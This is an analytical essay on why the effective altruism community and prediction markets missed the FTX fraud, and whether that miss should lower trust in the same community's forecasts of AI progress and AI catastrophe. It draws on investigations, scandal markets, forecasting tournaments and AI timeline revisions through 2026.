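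This last case shows that a public probability would not have been enough. Even if Metaculus had put the chance of default at 10%, no organisation had a rule that this should trigger an audit, a limit on how much money it took from FTX, or even a conversation.

### What EA's leaders knew

Effective Ventures (EV), the charity that housed CEA and several other EA organisations, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz reviewed tens of thousands of documents and conducted dozens of interviews. Zach Robinson's *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV* (2023) reports that Mintz found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud, including its trustees and project leaders. EV published no further details, to protect witnesses' confidences and its own legal privileges. It also paid FTX's bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received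 from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed Robinson's summary. He added that the three insiders who testified against Bankman-Fried had all said that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of the fraud.

This is good evidence about what people knew, but it doesn't show what they suspected or how they handled the warnings. Kagan, who had resigned from EV's board, wrote in *Quick Update on Leaving the Board of EV* that the investigation was narrow and dealt mainly with EV's legal exposure. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership* (2024) calls for a wider inquiry, though it also says it is "incredibly unlikely" that any of EA's leaders knew of the fraud or should have anticipated it.

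The Manifold market on the Future Fund's team concerned whether any member had suspected fraud. Longterm Wiki's *Will substantial evidence emerge by end of 2025 showing FTX Future Fund* preserves the criteria. A yes required substantial evidence, before the start of 2025, that at least one of the five members had once put the chance of substantial fraud at FTX or Alameda above 25%. Vague suspicions could count if the person had taken them seriously enough, but moral discomfort with crypto could not. The market resolved no, but a team member could still have privately thought the chance was 15%, which would have been high enough to justify asking some hard questions.

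### The case that everyone missed it

Scott Alexander defended the people who had trusted FTX, arguing that it is the finance industry's job to work out which financial firms are worse than they look. Venture capitalists, traders, competitors and hostile journalists all had more at stake or more expertise, he argued, and they missed FTX's problems too. He suggested that anyone who thinks a charity worker should have done better should start a company and use that skill to make billions.

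The testimony that only four people knew the secret strengthens this defence, because the people gossiping about Bankman-Fried's character did not know it and so could not have revealed it. One commenter under Kagan's post compared relying on rumours to running a bank whose main protection against fraud is the hope that its executives will hear about it.

Alexander's own examples weaken the defence somewhat. He says that a leading group of investigative reporters had taken $5 million from Bankman-Fried, that Democrats in Congress had taken $40 million, and that the main US securities regulator was moving towards an alliance with him. If so, some of the watchdogs had the same conflict of interest as EA, and their silence was not independent evidence that FTX was sound.

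Hindsight is also a problem, because checking FTX looks like little work only now that we know which check would have found something. When one effective altruist argued that even a 1% chance of such a scandal deserved someone's full attention, another asked them to list every other risk of at least 1% and name the people who would leave their jobs to study each one.

A rule based on probability alone fails for this reason, but EA had few donors whose failure could do this much damage. A list of donors ranked by their share of the movement's funding would have put Bankman-Fried near the top, even without any rumours about him. West favours having organisations check such donors by default instead of waiting for enough warning signs. These checks might not have uncovered the fraud, but they could have revealed the lack of a board and the limits of the audits.

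Even if outsiders could not tell an honest exchange from a fraudulent one, that would not justify a forecast of 2%. They should have stayed close to the rate at which exchanges lose customers' money, which was probably 5% or more for the last nine months. A forecast as low as 2% required some confidence that FTX was safer than most exchanges.

### Scandal markets

In the week of the collapse, Nathan Young tried to make private doubts public by opening prediction markets on whether well-known people in and around EA were committing fraud. According to Astral Codex Ten, some important people were alarmed and asked him to take the markets down, which he did. Other users then opened their own, often about "scandal" in general.

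Alexander liked scandal markets because people with damaging information rarely want to make a public accusation on limited evidence, and a market would let them trade on that information instead. He also thought a market would settle arguments after the event. A price of 1% would support those who said they could not have known, and a price of 66% would support those who said the signs were obvious. The 1% case is doubtful, because that price would show only that traders were not worried, not that there was nothing to find.

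He listed several ways such markets could go wrong. Traders might believe a false rumour. A market that requires a criminal conviction will miss most sexual assaults, because few reach court, while one that depends on somebody's opinion may influence that opinion.

Critics also objected that a corrupt billionaire could bet on his own innocence. The usual reply is that his bets would look suspicious and would let anyone who investigated him win more. This reply is weaker for Manifold, where traders could give their winnings to charity but not keep them.

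With permission from Austin Chen, Manifold's chief executive, Alexander tested whether he could manipulate a market about a scandal involving Chen. He spent play money worth about $2 to push the probability from 4% to 95%, and within 40 minutes other traders had brought it back to 4%. He considered this a good sign, but admitted that a real attacker might make smaller, less obvious bets.

The test is weak evidence about the FTX case, because the manipulation raised the price, while a fraudster would want to keep it low. Traders could see that 95% was absurd and could profit by correcting it. A price of 4% looks normal for a respected businessman, so only traders who already suspected him would have a reason to push it up.

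A scandal market on Bankman-Fried in early 2022 might still have helped people with doubts about him learn that others had doubts too. One person knew about the accounting at Alameda, another had heard about the token purchases, and others had different complaints. If each had traded a little, the price might have reached 10% or 15%.

### Would today's markets have priced the fraud?

Prediction markets have grown since then, from millions of dollars in monthly volume to billions by January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, although most of that volume is gambling. Sports made up 81% of the volume on Kalshi, the largest regulated American site, and 37% on Polymarket.

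In an analysis for Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus looked for markets that might help someone make a decision and found 2,821 that track risks such as wars, epidemics and bank failures. Their total volume was $3.8 billion, with a median of $82,000. Forecasters of FTX's default were offered reputation points instead of money.

A contract on the failure of an exchange would also avoid most of the problems with shorting FTT. The buyer cannot lose more than the stake, pays no regular fee to hold the contract and does not rely on the failing exchange for the payout. If enough people took the other side, someone could buy 40,000 contracts at an average of 5 cents, risking $2,000 for a possible payout of $40,000, which could fund serious research.

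It is harder to get traders interested before there is any news. The Asterisk analysis found that these markets are useful for monitoring known risks but not for detecting new ones, because only stories that are already big attract enough traders. Forecasts on obscure questions can be badly wrong. In December 2021, a thinly traded Kalshi market gave a 3% chance that German COVID cases would pass a certain level, and a week later the Omicron variant pushed them over it. Higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, which made up about a quarter of the sample.

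A prediction market would therefore probably have put a low probability on FTX becoming insolvent during the summer of 2022, when FTX still looked strong, and a much higher one after CoinDesk's article on 2 November, when customers still had a few days to withdraw.

An insider could have changed that by betting on FTX's failure. Polymarket traders use crypto wallets that can hide their identities, and Alexander describes several suspiciously well-timed bets, including one of $32,000 just before American forces captured Venezuela's president. He argues that insider trading makes prices more accurate, even though it is unfair to other traders. But only four people knew what had happened to FTX's deposits, and if one of them had bet heavily on its failure, the bet could have started the run that exposed them.

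## Whether the miss counts against the same community's AI forecasts

In Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about existential risk*, published in November 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that the collapse was a reason to trust effective altruists less about existential risks, which are threats that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Many effective altruists study these risks, and AI is near the top of their list. Cowen pointed out that hardly anyone connected with the Future Fund had noticed the existential risk to the fund itself, although nobody was better placed to see it. He therefore doubted that they could predict risks from far more complex and distant systems. He added that many real sources of existential risk come down to "hubris and human frailty", and that he would generally rather invest in talent and good institutions than fine-tune predictions.

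Cowen's post is five sentences long and can support several arguments. The Fund's staff may have failed to spot an existential risk, which they claimed to be good at. They may have shown poor judgement in general, which would be a reason to trust their other predictions less. Or they may tend to overlook human weakness in a way that also distorts their view of AI.

### Is a company's fraud the same kind of question as an AI takeover?

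Several effective altruists replied that Cowen had used one phrase for two unrelated things. Estimating the chance that FTX would fail required knowing about its accounts and its founder's honesty, whereas the chance of an AI takeover depends on what machines will be able to do and whether people can control them.

One commenter imagined an unknown forecaster who warns that a new disease, pigeon flu, will probably break out next month, and whose arguments are too technical to follow. If this person had made terrible predictions about Covid-19, Ebola and three other outbreaks, that would be a very good reason to ignore the warning. Elementary mistakes in a statistics paper would be a weaker reason, and a bad record at video games would hardly matter. The commenter thought Cowen was treating the failure to foresee FTX's collapse like the failed outbreak predictions, when it was closer to the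 statistics mistakes.

Scott Alexander made a similar point in a parody. A leading climatologist is wounded in a mass shooting, and the press asks why anyone should trust his models of the Earth's temperature in 2200 when he couldn't predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood. The parody has an obvious weakness, because the climatologist is one person and EA is a movement with many people who could have looked out for threats to it. Another effective altruist, who had at first agreed with Cowen's argument, changed their mind after rewriting the story so that a hurricane injures a group of leading climatologists. That would be a collective failure and much closer to the climatologists' subject, but it still seemed a poor reason to doubt their climate models.

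The Future Fund should lose more trust than even the hurricane comparison suggests. People trust climatologists for their knowledge of the climate, but the Fund, as another commenter pointed out, claimed expertise in existential risk more generally, and it missed a threat to itself. On EA's own assumptions, losing the Fund also made a global catastrophe more likely, because the Fund was paying for work to prevent one. This commenter lowered their trust in EA's risk estimates, but not by much.

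Missing the FTX collapse seems to count somewhat against the same community's AI forecasts. The two subjects have little in common, but a good forecaster approaches both by looking up base rates, imagining how things could go wrong and asking who has a reason to hide problems. One participant conceded that the focus on existential risk was misplaced but still thought it looked bad that a flagship organisation for the long-term future had not lasted a year.

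### Blind spots about people, and risks nobody has listed

Cowen's remark about human frailty connects FTX to AI more directly. A forecast of an AI catastrophe is partly a forecast about people: whether a company will release a system it has doubts about, whether worried employees will speak up, and whether anyone will listen. People in EA faced similar questions about Bankman-Fried and did not handle them well, so they could also misjudge AI companies even if they understand the technology.

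Cowen's argument is a reason to put less weight on the community's estimates of AI risk, but we can't tell from it whether those estimates are too high or too low. They could be too low, because someone who trusts ambitious founders too readily will probably underestimate the danger from their companies.

One critic of Cowen thought a better argument was that the miss is weaker evidence about the risks effective altruists study than about risks nobody has thought to study. Effective altruists had thought hard about AI risk, but few had considered whether FTX would fail. The philosopher Toby Ord had already tried to allow for unstudied risks in his book *The Precipice*, where he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unforeseen human causes at about 1 in 30 over the next century.

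Ord's estimate shows that the idea was familiar, but putting a number on unknown dangers does not help anyone find them. A group of critics within EA argued that a simple map of what the movement depended on would easily have revealed its exposure to FTX.

### How much one event should change a belief

Alexander also objects to drawing large lessons from single events. In a 2024 essay on Astral Codex Ten, he imagined someone who gives equal weight to two theories about pandemics caused by laboratory leaks. The chance of such a pandemic per decade is 33% under one theory and 10% under the other, so the overall estimate is about 21%. Proof that Covid-19 came from a laboratory should raise the estimate to 27.5%, and proof that it did not should lower the estimate to about 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous research at 27.5% should probably be alarmed at 20% too.

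Alexander thinks effective altruists overreacted to FTX by concluding that they should call out a deceptive chief executive quickly and that companies need strong boards. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. People then drew the opposite lessons, that nobody should accuse a chief executive without firm proof and that strong boards are dangerous. He thinks good judgement about such cases comes from looking at many of them.

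Alexander allows several exceptions, and two could apply here. A single event can justify a large change of mind if it exposes a deeper flaw in someone's model of the world, or if they had thought it almost impossible. Someone who had put the chance of fraud at FTX at 1 in 1,000 should rethink more than someone who had put it at 1 in 20. He also accepts that a scandal can help people act together on a problem they already knew about, even if it teaches them little.

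Effective altruists disagreed about whether to count FTX as a single event. One said people should react roughly as if Bankman-Fried had tried to commit an $8 billion fraud and narrowly failed, rather than as if eight effective altruists had each committed a $1 billion fraud. Others replied that FTX's other founders had also said they supported effective altruism, and that groupthink and poor governance existed elsewhere in the movement.

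A calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose an observer starts with a 30% belief that a group forecasts poorly, and that poor forecasters would miss something like FTX 98% of the time. If good forecasters would miss it with probability *g*, then after the miss the observer's belief that the group is poor should be

0.3 × 0.98 / (0.3 × 0.98 + 0.7 × *g*).

| How often good forecasters would miss it (*g*) | Belief that the group is poor, after the miss |
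|---|---|
| 90% | 32% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 10% | 81% |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the dispute is about the value of *g*. Those who say that everyone missed FTX think *g* is close to 90% or higher, in which case the miss barely matters. Cowen's point about how close the Fund's staff were to the danger implies a lower value.

The right value also depends on what counts as missing the collapse. If it means failing to predict the fraud, even 90% may be too low, since only four people knew about the fraud and professional investors missed it too. If it means failing to plan for the bankruptcy of one of the movement's largest donors, good forecasters should have done better, and 50% is easier to defend.

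The FTX miss is weaker evidence about this group's AI forecasts than about its forecasting in general. Suppose that 70% of poor forecasting groups make bad forecasts about AI, and so do 50% of good ones. Increasing the chance that this group is poor at forecasting from 30% to 46% would then increase the chance that its AI forecasts are bad from 56% to only 59%. A closer link between the two skills would give a larger increase, but the group's record on AI is much better evidence than the FTX miss.

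### The Future Fund's own AI forecasts

The Fund published its AI forecasts seven weeks before FTX filed for bankruptcy. On 23 September 2022, it launched a competition for work that would inform its assumptions about AI, with prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million (*Future Fund Worldview Prize*, EA Forum, 2022). Beckstead wrote the announcement and supplied the probabilities, which he said did not necessarily represent the views of the rest of the team. The forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined roughly as AI that can do any job a person can for $25 an hour or less.

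| Claim | Beckstead's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and go extinct or lose much of their potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

The Fund would decide who had changed its mind. As a check on its fairness, it planned to have a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, review some of the entries. The panel could recommend prizes that the Fund had failed to award. The Fund also offered $200,000 prizes for the best new statement or critique of its position, even if it changed no probabilities.

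Beckstead thought it "really possible" that the concern about AI was a misguided sideshow, and he wanted to find out before the Fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it. He also listed the misuse of AI by people seeking power as one of two main dangers, so the Fund had not ignored human failings. FTX never received this kind of serious scrutiny. One of the Fund's defenders noted that anyone could have proposed investigating Bankman-Fried in its earlier competition for project ideas, but that nobody seemed to have done so. But people hoping for a donor's money have little reason to suggest investigating him.

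Beckstead later added a note saying the Fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes. Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 for six winning entries, and called its plan for the contest the "spiritual successor" to the Fund's. It separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament whose results it considered the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

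### How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

That tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts on particular risks. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems achieved.

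| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad was close to the 2% chance that Metaculus users gave FTX of defaulting. A single mistake about the pace of AI could explain all four surprises, since the questions are related, so they are not four independent failures. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

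More recent forecasts have usually erred in the same direction. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups and with his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

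Forecasters also underestimated how long a task AI could complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert forecast was that AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median superforecaster forecast was 3.5 hours. According to Todd, AI had already reached three hours in April.

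In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous one by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off".

Some forecasts were right, and others predicted faster progress than has occurred. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic output by now. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, although their median dates were somewhat later. Progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in their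 scenario, but Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts.

Alexander's co-authors at the AI Futures Project have since revised their dates several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) shortened their timelines only slightly and reported somewhat more confidence in them.

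Less than three months later they changed their minds. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November, and they acknowledged that the model had been wrong. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. All the authors now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

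Others' forecasts have moved the same way. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and adds that there are still many sceptics.

These revisions are weaker evidence than the tournament scores because nobody can yet check the new dates. Several of them also respond to the same METR report, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. But like the tournament scores, the revisions suggest that past forecasts underestimated AI progress. A reader who distrusts this community because of its record on AI should therefore expect progress to be faster than the community has forecast.

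### Why forecasts of catastrophe are different

Beckstead's table separates the question of when AGI will arrive from how likely it is to end in disaster if it does. The track record so far is about timing, so it can't show whether his 15% estimate for disaster was too high or too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants who disagreed widely about the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put it at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

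Waiting until 2100 would not settle the disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group. The sceptics gave humanity a 99.88% chance of surviving until then and the concerned group gave it 80%, a ratio of only 1.25. If humanity does survive, an observer who started out undecided between the two groups should believe the sceptics with a probability of about 56%. If there is a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to check the forecasts. The participants therefore looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

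Accuracy on other questions hasn't helped identify whom to believe either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress weakens any argument for low risk that relies on slow progress, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about catastrophe.

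The FTX miss is more relevant to forecasts of AI catastrophe than to forecasts of AI progress. Benchmark scores follow trends that a forecaster can extrapolate, whereas the chance of a disaster depends partly on whether companies are honest about problems and whether anyone can stop them. Cowen's doubts therefore remain reasonable for forecasts of catastrophe.

### Whether forecasting is worth paying for

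Cowen's preference for funding talent and institutions finds support in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an April 2026 essay by a former number-one forecaster on Manifold who also made a five-figure profit on real-money markets. The author estimates that EA donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, with few concrete results, while other EA projects have saved lives from malaria or freed hens from cages. The author suspects that donors keep paying because forecasting is part of the community's culture and because it is a game that feels like useful work.

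Readers offered some counterexamples. One uses prediction markets on nuclear war to decide when to evacuate a conference venue and how many emergency supplies to keep there. Another credited the markets with making the news media less overconfident than in 2016, when some outlets gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance of winning. A third replied that PredictIt priced her victory at 83 cents that October and PredictWise, a forecasting site that combined prices from several markets, put it at 91, while the statistician Nate Silver's model gave her a 68% chance the night before the vote.

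One reader defended a different kind of forecasting, with *AI 2027* as the example, in which a small team thinks deeply about a subject and mainly produces a new way of understanding it. The essay's author expected the aggressive predictions in *AI 2027* to prove wrong, but the boldest are about 2027 and have yet to be tested.
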